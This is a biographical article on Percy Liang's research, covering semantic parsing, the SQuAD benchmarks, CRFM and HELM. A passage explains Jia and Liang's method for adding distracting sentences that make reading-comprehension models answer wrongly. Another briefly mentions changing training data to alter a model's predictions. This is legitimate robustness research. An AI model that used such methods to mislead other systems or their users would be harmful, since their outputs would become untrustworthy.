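# Percy Liang: career and work from MIT and Berkeley to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models

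## Education and doctoral research, 1999 to 2012

Percy Liang is an American computer scientist and Stanford University professor who directs the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Liang works on machine learning, in which a programmer supplies examples and a procedure for fitting a model to them instead of writing the rules by hand. Much of that work concerns natural language processing, the use of computers to handle human language. The biography printed with *Marin* (2026), Liang's invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, credits Liang with the reading test SQuAD and with coining the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It also lists two companies that Liang co-founded, Together AI and Simile AI, and the open model project Marin.

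In outline, the career runs as follows:

- 1999 and 2000: bronze, then silver, at the International Olympiad in Informatics
- 2004 and 2005: bachelor's and master's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 2011: doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley
- 2012: postdoctoral position at Google, then the Stanford faculty
- 2016: SQuAD
- 2021: founding of CRFM
- 2020s: Together AI, Simile AI and Marin
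- 2026: full professor

Stanford University (2026) lists Liang's promotion to Professor of Computer Science as effective April 1, 2026. That date explains why his department profile, Stanford University's *Percy Liang*, gives his new title in the heading but "Associate Professor" in the older biography underneath.

### Olympiads and MIT

Liang, then a student in New Mexico, competed twice for the United States in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest in which high-school students write programs to solve algorithmic problems. A USENIX report on the 1999–2000 American season, Liang's last year of eligibility, records a first, a second and a third place for Liang in the contests leading up to the olympiad. Coursalytics' *Percy Liang*, a profile in a course directory, lists second place at the 2002 world finals of the ACM ICPC, the main programming competition for university teams.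 Liang returned to the olympiad as deputy leader of the American team in 2003, 2006 and 2008.

Liang's master's thesis at MIT, *Semi-Supervised Learning for Natural Language* (Liang, 2005), which Michael Collins supervised, addressed a problem that also runs through the doctoral work. Most successful learning methods were supervised, so they needed labeled data, inputs that someone had matched by hand with the correct outputs. Labels are expensive and each new task needs a new set, while raw text costs almost nothing. Liang asked how much raw text could help when added to a small labeled set.

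In the thesis, Liang tried this on two tasks, finding the names of people, organizations and places in English and German, and splitting Chinese sentences, which have no spaces, into words. For Chinese, Liang used raw text to compute the mutual information of neighboring characters, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. It is much lower across a word boundary than inside a word, so a low value suggests a break. For names, an algorithm grouped words that appear in similar contexts, so that a name missing from the labeled examples could still share a group with names that were there. Liang added this information to a supervised model as features, which improved performance on all five datasets. Liang also tried scoring a whole candidate word or name at once instead of tagging it piece by piece, but this helped less, and only on some of the datasets.

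### Two advisers at Berkeley

Liang had two doctoral advisers. Michael I. Jordan works on statistical machine learning, including probability models with hidden variables and methods for fitting them. Dan Klein works on natural language processing, especially parsing, which means recovering a sentence's grammatical structure. The publication list on Liang's Stanford University profile shows both influences. It includes papers on sampling methods and the theory of estimators, as well as papers on sound change and on learning bilingual dictionaries from monolingual texts. It also includes several papers on the automatic analysis of computer programs.

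Liang's main doctoral project combined all of this. Liang, Jordan and Klein built a system that learned to answer questions from a database, and described it in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (2011), which is also the title of Liang's thesis. They presented a ten-page version at a computational linguistics conference in June 2011 and published the full article in a journal two years later.

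### Learning from answers

The project belongs to semantic parsing: turning a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can run, such as a database query. Researchers call that expression the logical form. Question-answering systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Lunar and Chat-80, relied on hand-written rules, which worked in one narrow domain and were hard to extend. From the 1990s researchers trained parsers on examples instead, but each example needed a logical form that a person had written. For "What is the highest point in Florida?" it looked like this:

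`answer(A,highest(A,(place(A),loc(A,B),const(B,stateid(florida)))))`

Far more people can look up the answer to a question than can reliably write its logical form. Liang and colleagues therefore trained their system on questions and answers alone, leaving it to infer the logical forms. James Clarke and colleagues had already published a system of this kind in 2010.

The system's logical forms are trees. Each node holds a predicate, which is the database's name for a kind of thing or a relation, and each edge specifies which entries have to match. The tree for "major city in California" selects everything that is a city, is major and lies in California. Superlatives are harder because the grammar of "most populous city" puts *city* at the top, but the computation has to find the maximum over the whole set of cities. The system keeps the grammatical structure, marks the population node, and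 applies "most" higher in the tree, once the full set is available. Keeping the trees close to the sentence makes them easier to search for.

Take the phrase "states that border Texas", one of the paper's own illustrations, with the answer Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico and Oklahoma.

The system begins by proposing candidates. A short hand-made list says which words may trigger which predicates, and in its simplest version the list is very loose: any common noun may stand for any of the noun-like predicates. *States* could mean `state`, but also `city`. The system may also insert predicates such as `border` or `loc` ("lies in") between two others without any word to prompt them. So the candidates could include these two:

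- Form A: every `state` that stands in the `border` relation to Texas
- Form B: every `city` that stands in the `loc` relation to Texas

A filter uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to discard nonsensical forms, such as one that compares a state with the number 3. It runs each form on a simplified database that holds only kinds of things. Even so, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the question, so the system keeps only the 100 best-scoring trees for each stretch of words, a shortcut called beam search.

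Next it runs the candidates on the database. Form A returns the four states, while Form B incorrectly returns Houston, Dallas and other Texan cities.

Then it adjusts its preferences. Each candidate *z* for a question *x* has a list of feature counts φ, for example how often the word *states* triggers `state`, and each feature has a weight in θ. Counts times weights add up to a score, and the scores become probabilities:

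$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\phi(x,z)\cdot\theta)}{\sum_{z'} \exp(\phi(x,z')\cdot\theta)}$$

Training adjusts the weights to put as much probability as possible on the candidates with the right answer, less a small penalty for large weights. The push on each weight is its feature's average count among the candidates that gave the right answer, minus its average count among all candidates. For the result behind this, the paper cites a monograph that Jordan co-wrote. All weights start at zero, so if A and B were the only candidates, each would start with probability ½. The feature "*states* means `state`" occurs only in A, so its weight gets a push of 1 − ½ = +½, and the weight for "*states* means `city`" gets 0 − ½ = −½. In the paper's trained example, the first of these weights is 3.262, and form A as a whole scores 13.184.

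The system then repeats the whole procedure, five times by default, using the improved weights to generate new candidates. The search is unguided at first, and at least one surviving candidate produces the right answer for only about 30 percent of the training questions. The system skips the rest. What it learns from the easy questions improves the search on the harder ones, and within a few rounds the share of questions with a correct candidate reaches about 97 percent. The procedure is not guaranteed to converge, but in practice it did.

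### Right for the wrong reason

The worry is that the training signal rewards any logical form that gives the right answer, even if its reasoning is wrong. If a question asks for the most sparse state, the correct form picks the state with the lowest population density, which is Alaska. But a form that picks the state with the highest elevation also returns Alaska.

Liang and colleagues found this error in a trained model, which essentially always interpreted *sparse* as elevation and never as density. Such a model answers the Alaska question correctly, but for the sparsest state bordering Nevada it would choose California, which has the highest mountain, instead of Idaho. Only a question to which the two readings give different answers can show which is correct, and a small training set may not contain one.

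Liang and his coauthors addressed this problem in one of their two datasets, a collection of queries about job postings. With the original database, close to half of the queries had the same answer, no jobs at all, so many wrong forms would have produced the right answer. They replaced it with a random database of 100 jobs, in which each possible fact held with probability 0.8. Two unrelated one-condition queries then return the same set of jobs with probability (0.8² + 0.2²)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. The fix is neat but only suits an experiment, because it lets a job have several employers and people with real databases can't randomize them.

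### Results

Both datasets were established benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. GEO has 880 questions about US geography, averaging 8.5 words each, and JOBS has 640 job queries, averaging 9.8 words. GEO uses only 280 different words.

The paper reports a basic version of the system, which uses the loose trigger list, and an augmented version, which adds a hand-picked typical word for each predicate, such as *city* for `city`. The main competing systems were Clarke and colleagues' system; parsers by Luke Zettlemoyer and Liang's former supervisor Michael Collins; a 2010 parser by Tom Kwiatkowski and colleagues; and Precise, a 2003 system by Ana-Maria Popescu and colleagues that matched words to the database without learning.

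| Benchmark | System | Learned from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEO, 250 training and 250 test questions | Clarke and colleagues | answers | 73.2 |
| | Clarke and colleagues | logical forms | 80.4 |
| | Liang and colleagues, basic | answers | 84.0 |
| | Liang and colleagues, augmented | answers | 87.6 |
| GEO, standard comparison | Zettlemoyer and Collins (2007) | logical forms | 86.1 |
| | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | logical forms | 88.9 |
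| | Liang and colleagues, basic | answers | 87.9 |
| | Liang and colleagues, augmented | answers | 91.4 |
| JOBS | Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005) | logical forms | 79.3 |
| | Precise | no learning | 88.0 |
| | Liang and colleagues, basic | answers | 90.7 |
| | Liang and colleagues, augmented | answers | 95.0 |

The figures for Zettlemoyer and Collins count correct logical forms, while those for Liang's system count correct answers, which is a more forgiving test. The difference probably matters little here, because Kwiatkowski's parser scored 88.2 percent on logical forms and 88.9 percent on answers.

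The comparison with Clarke's system is the most convincing, because both systems learned from answers and the gap was wide. Even the basic version of Liang's system answered 27 more of the 250 questions correctly. A good explanation is that Clarke's method learned from a question only when its top-ranked logical form gave the right answer, so it needed a decent parser before it could begin, while Liang's learned whenever any of the candidates it had kept gave the right answer.

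The evidence for the claim to beat every existing system is weaker. On the standard GEO test, the basic version scored just below Kwiatkowski's parser, and the augmented version's lead of 2.5 points amounts to seven questions. (The text gives 280 test questions and a table caption gives 200, but the percentages only correspond to whole numbers of questions with 280.) That lead also depends on the extra words, about twenty of them for GEO. One is *sparse*, which was linked by hand to low density, so the augmented version could not make the Alaska mistake. Still, supplying twenty words is far less work than writing hundreds of logical forms, and it was surprising that the system matched parsers that had those forms.

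The experiments did not measure the saving in labor. The researchers produced the answers for GEO by running the existing hand-written logical forms on the database, rather than having people write them.

Their error analysis covers 34 mistakes from one development run. Nine came from the model relying too heavily on common patterns. For example, it interpreted *state of Nevada* as a state bordering Nevada because so many questions are about borders. Eight began with a tool that mislabeled nouns and verbs. In seven, the model picked the wrong meaning for a word, such as the state of Mississippi instead of the river. The model could not represent some phrases at all. "A state with a river that traverses its capital" needs a second link, from *its* back to *state*, which a tree does not allow.

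The larger limit was that the system could answer questions only about what was in its database. It could handle fairly intricate questions about GEO, but that database has just 43 predicates besides its names and numbers. Search-based systems of the time could retrieve text on almost any subject but could not compute an answer from its parts. Liang and colleagues thought their method could move toward open-ended questions, perhaps with a noisy database that software had extracted from text, but they left that as future work. Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2012 and then, according to AcademicJobs' *Percy Liang*, joined the computer science faculty at Stanford.

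## Stanford from 2012: semantic parsing, SQuAD and honors

### Questions for a much larger database

At Stanford, Liang and three colleagues extended learning from answers beyond the small geography database. In *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013), they trained a parser for Freebase, a general-knowledge database with 41 million entities, 19,000 properties and 596 million facts. The Berkeley system's loose trigger list would produce far too many candidate logical forms for a database that large, so the new parser needed a better way to predict which properties a question was about.

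The parser guessed what phrases meant mainly by using text from the web. The researchers took 15 million short statements that other groups' software had extracted from web pages and compared them with Freebase. *Born in* connects Barack Obama with Honolulu in the text, and the Freebase property `PlaceOfBirth` connects the same pair, so the phrase may well mean that property. The overlap is noisy (*born in* also shares four pairs with the property for the date a marriage ended), so the parser uses it as one feature among many and learns how much weight to give it.

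Some questions barely name a relation. In "What government does Chile have?", the verb is little help because *have* matched 203 relations. For these cases the researchers added an operation called bridging. Once the parser has recognized a country and a form of government, it tries every property that can link those two types.

They also needed harder questions. They built a dataset called WebQuestions by starting with "Where was Barack Obama born?", entering parts of it into Google's search suggestions, and repeating this with the suggested questions until they had visited a million. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, tried to answer a random 100,000 of them from Freebase pages, for three cents per question. At least two workers gave the same answer for 6,642 questions, and the final dataset has 5,810.

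The parser scored 31.4 percent on the WebQuestions test, against 26.9 percent for a version without the new components. On an older set of 917 Freebase questions, it scored 62 percent, while the best previous parser scored 59. That lead is only about eight test questions, but the new parser was trained without the hand-written logical forms that the earlier one had learned from.

The gap between 62 and 31 percent partly reflects differences between the two datasets. People wrote the older questions starting from Freebase's properties, and both parsers had a hand-made list of the entities. WebQuestions came from what people type into a search engine, and the parser had to find each entity among 41 million. Some of the reference answers were also poor because workers could choose only from what was on the page. For example, the answer for what James Madison was "most famous for" was being president,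 not writing the Bill of Rights.

Berant and colleagues also found an unexpected advantage in running every candidate on the database. People usually ask questions that have an answer, so a logical form that returns nothing is probably wrong. When they removed the features that count the results, accuracy on development questions fell from 71.3 to 58.6 percent on the older set and from 32.9 to 28.0 percent on WebQuestions.

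### SQuAD

Even a perfect Freebase parser can't answer a question if the fact is missing from Freebase. Another option is to find the answer in text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which Liang co-wrote with three others, introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages.

Existing reading tests were either good or large. MCTest had questions that people wrote about short stories, but its 2,640 questions were too few to train the models of the time. Software generated the large sets, one of which had 1.4 million questions, by removing a word from a text for the model to fill in.

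For SQuAD, the researchers picked 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent pages of English Wikipedia and split them into paragraphs. Crowdworkers, who earned $9 an hour, spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The researchers asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, since a system can answer a question that repeats the passage just by matching words. This produced 107,785 questions.

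Every answer in SQuAD is a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. This rules out some good questions, such as those that call for a summary or a yes or no. But a program can easily compare two spans, whereas free-form answers are hard to grade automatically because they can be right in many wordings. SQuAD offers no multiple-choice options, so a system has to choose among all the spans in the passage. Random guessing got 1.3 percent of the answers exactly right.

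SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the words *a*, *an* and *the*. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the system gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

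Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system answers "monsoon trough". Without *the*, the reference has four words. Both of the system's words are among them, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. If a question has several reference answers, the system gets its best score against any of them. The final F1 is the average over all questions.

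A simple baseline, which chose the candidate answer whose surrounding words overlapped most with the question, had an F1 of 20 percent. The researchers' own model, a logistic regression with 180 million features, reached 51.0 percent. It found the right sentence 79.3 percent of the time, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong words within the sentence. Humans scored 86.8 percent on F1 and 77.0 percent on exact match.

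That human score depends on how it was measured. At least two extra workers had answered each test question, and Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one person's answer against the others'. Most mismatches were like the monsoon example, where people agreed on the answer but not on how much of the phrase to highlight. On SQuAD 1.1, a revised version of the dataset, the human F1 was 91.2 percent. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, reports a human F1 of only 80.7 percent on SQuAD, measured by a different method.

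### Distracting sentences

Within a year, the best model's F1 had risen to 84.7 percent. Liang and the doctoral student Robin Jia doubted that these models understood what they read. A model could do well by finding a sentence that shared words with the question and picking out a name or date of the right type. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested this by adding a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it.

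One question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage is John Elway. A leading model answered correctly until Jia and Liang added this sentence to the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It then answered Jeff Dean.

They generated these sentences largely by program:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. The program swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones.
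2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

This left up to five versions of each sentence. In the main test, the program tried them all on the model and kept the one that lowered its score the most. Across 16 published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied closely failed, they had taken their answer from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time.

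Choosing the worst of five is a harsh test. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 percent, because people given five chances to make a mistake will sometimes make one. Adding one randomly chosen approved sentence gives a fairer comparison. Humans then lost only 3.4 points, while the models' average still dropped to about 47 percent.

To test whether a model could learn to resist the attack, Jia and Liang retrained one with distracting sentences in its training data. Its F1 on the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4 percent, but fell to 39.2 percent when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean. Liang had seen the same problem, a model giving right answers for the wrong reason, in the Alaska example at Berkeley, but this model had no logical form to inspect.

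### Questions with no answer

SQuAD's design was partly at fault. The passage always contained the answer, so a model only had to find the most likely span and never had to check whether it answered the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) therefore created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the passages did not answer.

Crowdworkers also wrote the new questions. Each had to be about the passage and have something in it that looked like an answer. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and the question is what the treaty was called. A system gets full credit for declining to answer and none for answering "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which the passage also mentions.

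The best model the researchers tested had an F1 of 85.8 percent on SQuAD 1.1, 5.4 points below humans. When they trained and tested the same design on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 66.3 percent, 23.2 points below the human score of 89.5. A program that never answered would have scored 48.9. Unanswerable questions produced by software were much easier to spot, so it was worth paying people to write the new ones. Of 100 sampled questions that people had written to be unanswerable, seven did have an answer in the passage.

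### Past the human score

It took less than ten months for a system to beat the human scores on SQuAD 2.0. Stanford University's official leaderboard gives these dates:

| Test and measure | Human score | First system above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | 82.3 | Microsoft Research Asia, 82.7 | January 3, 2018 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 91.2 | Microsoft Research Asia, 91.7 | September 26, 2018 |
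| SQuAD 2.0, exact match | 86.8 | HIT and iFLYTEK, 87.1 | March 20, 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 89.45 | HIT and iFLYTEK, 89.47 | March 20, 2019 |

The system from HIT and iFLYTEK, two Chinese institutions, built on BERT, a Google language model trained on a large amount of text before being adapted to particular tasks. A BERT system had already topped the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard in October 2018.

These results do not show that computers could read as well as people by 2019. The human score on SQuAD 1.1 came from one person at a time, while a model trained on 87,599 examples can learn how much of a phrase workers tend to highlight. If the standard were *NewsQA*'s figure of 80.7 percent, models would have passed it in January 2017, a few months before Jia and Liang showed how easily one sentence could make them answer incorrectly.

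SQuAD is no longer a useful measure of ability. The highest scores on both versions date from 2021 and leave almost no room for improvement. Liang later moved to much broader testing with HELM, a benchmark that covers many tasks and metrics.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Jia and Liang's attack could show that a model was relying on the wrong cues, but not where it had picked them up. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, looked for the source in the training data. They wanted to know how a prediction would change if a given training example had counted for slightly more or less. Retraining the model once for every example would answer that, at enormous cost. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate it from a single trained model:

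$$\text{influence} = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_i)$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The right-hand term measures how training example *zᵢ* affects the model's weights, and the left-hand term measures how the error on the test case changes as the weights change. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights move in each direction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that, with this choice of sign, a positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

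For a model with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by computing only its products with particular vectors. They used the scores to debug models, find mistakes in datasets, and make invisible changes to training images that altered the model's predictions.

The mathematics strictly holds only for models simpler than modern neural networks, although Koh and Liang found the estimates useful for more complex models too. The estimates are also less reliable for large groups of examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the formula assumes a small change in the weights, but removing a whole group can cause a large one. Their proposed correction brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

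### Early grants for AI safety

Two funders supported Liang's work on reliability as research on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's record for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* lists a recommended grant of $255,160 to Liang. According to the project summary, a self-driving system could do well on validation tests without understanding the human values behind the behavior it had learned. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, began funding such research in 2015. The first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

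A larger grant came from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It first gave Liang $25,000 in March 2017 to plan a proposal. In May it recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students, as Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records. Liang expected to spend about 20 percent of research time on the work. The possible topics were:

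- defending models against adversarial attacks
- verifying that machine-learning systems do what their designers intended
- models that know what they don't know
- using language to tell a system what its goals are

Liang argued that researchers could measure progress on these topics now, and that the principles they found were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks later, though that would be much harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most. They attributed this largely to differing intuitions and left the agenda open. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1.5 million over three years.

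The SQuAD 2.0 paper has almost the same title as the third topic of the 2017 grant, but it lists funding from Facebook and a government fellowship for Jia, not the grant.

### CodaLab and the honors

Liang also worked on making experiments easier to repeat. A paper's text rarely contains everything another researcher needs to get the same numbers. CodaLab Worksheets, an online platform that Stanford University credits Liang with creating, stores an experiment's code, data and results, along with the commands that produced each result. The papers on SQuAD, the distracting sentences and SQuAD 2.0 all end with a link to their experiments there. The SQuAD leaderboard's organizers also kept the test questions secret and asked competitors to submit their models, so that the organizers could run the models themselves to produce every published score.

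The honors listed in Liang's Stanford biography include three awards for promising early-career faculty: the Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship (2014), the Sloan Research Fellowship (2015) and the National Science Foundation's CAREER award (2016). He also won the IJCAI Computers and Thought Award (2016), a leading prize for young AI researchers, for his work on semantic parsing and on learning models with hidden variables, sometimes from weak supervision such as answers alone.

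The fifth is the US government's Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE). The National Science Foundation cited Liang for innovations in machine learning and semantic parsing, and for commitment to reproducible research and teaching. Like the IJCAI citation, this one does not mention SQuAD. The foundation lists the award under 2016, while Stanford's biography dates it to 2019. The foundation probably uses the year of nomination, and the White House did not announce the recipients until July 2019.

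## Founding the Center for Research on Foundation Models

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Liang's earlier work made him an unlikely convert. The Berkeley parser had used explicit logical forms, and Jia and Liang had shown that one added sentence could easily mislead a model without them. GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next piece of a text, yet it could answer questions, summarize, translate and reformat dates. "I would not have started a center based on BERT," Liang told Chris Potts, a Stanford colleague, in a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast.

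The center grew out of a smaller idea, which was to train a GPT-3 at Stanford. Liang raised it with Chris Ré, another Stanford computer scientist, and then with Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and others at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). They decided that a copy of GPT-3 would be impressive but would make little use of what a university has and a software company lacks, such as a law school and a medical school. In the spring of 2021, Liang went around campus and found that many people were already working on such models or wanted to.

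The institute announced the Center for Research on Foundation Models on August 18, 2021, with Liang as director and more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) explains that the center was founded mainly because a few companies had most of the computing power and expertise needed to train these models, and often withheld the data and code others would need to reproduce the work. Liang did not expect to compete with OpenAI or Google, but he thought a model of about 20 billion parameters would be large enough for much of the research.

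Potts asked how independent the center could be when technology companies fund universities' research and hire their students. Liang compared the center to someone who finds a security flaw. The center would tell the company first, allow time for a fix, and go public if none came. As of June 2022, this situation had not arisen.

### What a foundation model is

The center's founding report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), has more than a hundred authors, with Rishi Bommasani first and Liang last. It defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the raw data. For example, software hides a word, as in "I like ___ sprouts", and the model has to fill it in. Nobody has to label the data, so the cost of labeling,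 which Liang's master's thesis had tried to reduce, no longer limits the size of the training set. People can adapt the model by training it further on one task or just by giving it written instructions, called a prompt.

The report organizes the subject around two ideas. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training without anyone having built it in. Homogenization means that more and more applications share the same parts. Bommasani and colleagues see both increasing over thirty years:

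| Stage | What emerges from training | What applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | how to do the task | the learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | also the features of the data to use | the design of the network |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | also general abilities, such as learning from a prompt | the model itself |

Liang's Berkeley parser belongs in the first row because people designed its features and training determined only the weights. The standard example for the last row is GPT-3. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times that size and could take on a new task from a prompt alone, which its makers had neither trained it to do nor expected.

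By 2021 researchers were building nearly all the best language systems on a handful of models, including BERT. An improvement to one of those models could benefit every system built on it, but a bias or security hole could also spread to all of them. Liang called this "a double-edged sword" in Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021). The inherited flaws are more worrying because a model's abilities emerge during training, so nobody has a full list of its flaws.

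*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested part of this concern by examining whether different systems fail the same people, so that someone rejected by one system is rejected everywhere. Training the systems on the same data appeared to make this worse. That makes the concern plausible for systems that share a whole model, although sharing a model is different from sharing data.

### The dispute over the name

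The center's members spent several weeks choosing the name and ran a tournament among the candidates, which included "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". "Language model" was too narrow, because some of these models handle images or proteins. They settled on "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished by itself and a badly built one endangers whatever stands on it.

Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, told the center's first workshop that the models were "castles in the air". He accepted the method of training a large general model and then adapting it, which his own group had used for object detection in 2014, but objected that the name suggested a basis for all of AI. In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), Malik argued that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that language models had no such grounding. He also wanted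 universities to pursue a range of approaches, because he had seen the field over-invest in its current methods for forty years.

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) replied that they had deliberately avoided the word "foundational". They described the models as foundations for applications and as only one component of an AI system. They also pointed out that foundation models can learn from more than text. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcripts. These examples answer the complaint about perception better than the one about action, since a model trained on videos still does not act in the world. Their best example for action was PIGLeT, which joined a language model to a model of how physical objects change.

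Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two longtime critics of relying on neural networks alone, objected that a foundation has to be reliable. Programmers can build on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files correctly almost every time. As a counterexample, *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) gives a story in which a thirsty person with a cold has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis also accused the founding report of assuming that such problems would somehow get solved, and of neglecting linguistics, psychology and older kinds of machine learning.

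Liang largely agreed with them about reliability. He had already said in Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) that foundation models were "shaky foundations", and that a foundation was not the whole house. Bommasani and Liang suggested using the models for quick guesses and combining them with slower, more logical methods. They defended the name as a description of the models' role, since other systems are built on them whether or not the models are sound. That defense is fair, but few people outside the field would take the word "foundation" as a warning.

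Some of Marcus and Davis's other points are now outdated. They called the models "lousy at arithmetic" and described their practical impact as modest outside a few uses such as translation and web search. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that by that year AI had 1.2 billion consumer users and models had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

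Another complaint was that the new name hid earlier criticism. In December 2020 Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper about large language models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Tech Brew that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history. Bommasani and Liang accepted that this could happen, but answered that writers should supply the history and that the criticisms mattered more once other systems depended on the models.

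The linguist Emily Bender asked whether "don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to use the models, and worried that the center would draw attention away from all other research. Bommasani and Liang wrote that the current course was not inevitable, and that many of the center's members also did research unrelated to foundation models or at odds with them. Liang's own case supports Bender's worry about attention. He told Potts in 2022 that he found something "fundamentally dissatisfying" about foundation models, because nobody can construct them to be correct, as one can with logic. But he also said that "all my attention is placed on it right now".

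### HELM

If the foundations were shaky, someone had to find out where. Liang thought a university was well placed to do this, and the center's main attempt was HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Liang, Bommasani and Tony Lee led the team of 50. SQuAD had tested one skill with two closely related scores. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, instead ran many tests, which they called scenarios, and tried to score each on seven measures:

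- accuracy: how often the model is right
- calibration: whether its confidence is justified, so that it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure
- robustness: accuracy when the input has typos and similar changes
- fairness: accuracy when the input changes in other ways, for example into another dialect
- bias in the text it produces
- toxicity, or offensive content, in that text
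- efficiency: the time and computing power it needs

The benefit is clearest in a single scenario, such as NarrativeQA, which consists of questions about stories. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy, at 72.6 percent, but scored only 38.9 percent on robustness. The accuracy score alone would not have shown that small changes to the text could cut the model's score almost in half. However, the robustness score counts only the model's worst result across several altered versions of an input, so a user who makes one typo should see a smaller drop.

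The relationship between accuracy and calibration also varied by task. More accurate models had less justified confidence on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but more justified confidence on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. A company choosing a model for a task where confident mistakes are dangerous would need to know which pattern applied to that task.

HELM covered 42 scenarios, all in English, and 30 models from 12 organizations. The team tried to score 16 core scenarios on every measure, and managed 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and measure. The other 26 scenarios examined particular abilities and risks, such as reasoning, copying copyrighted text and writing disinformation.

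Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9 percent of the core scenarios, or about three of the sixteen. HELM raised this to 96 percent. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had originally been tested on entirely different datasets, so no one could compare them from their published results. Results on a shared dataset were not always comparable either, because changing the prompt format could move the same model's score from 30 to 80 percent on the same scenario. The team gave every model the same prompts, generally with five worked examples. This made the comparison fair, but a model that did poorly with those prompts might do well with others.

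OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first in accuracy, robustness and fairness. The Anthropic model ranked in the top three in all three with a tenth of TNLG v2's parameters. These were the only two large models in the test trained to follow instructions, so that training probably mattered more than size. Models that anyone could download trailed the best restricted ones on every core scenario.

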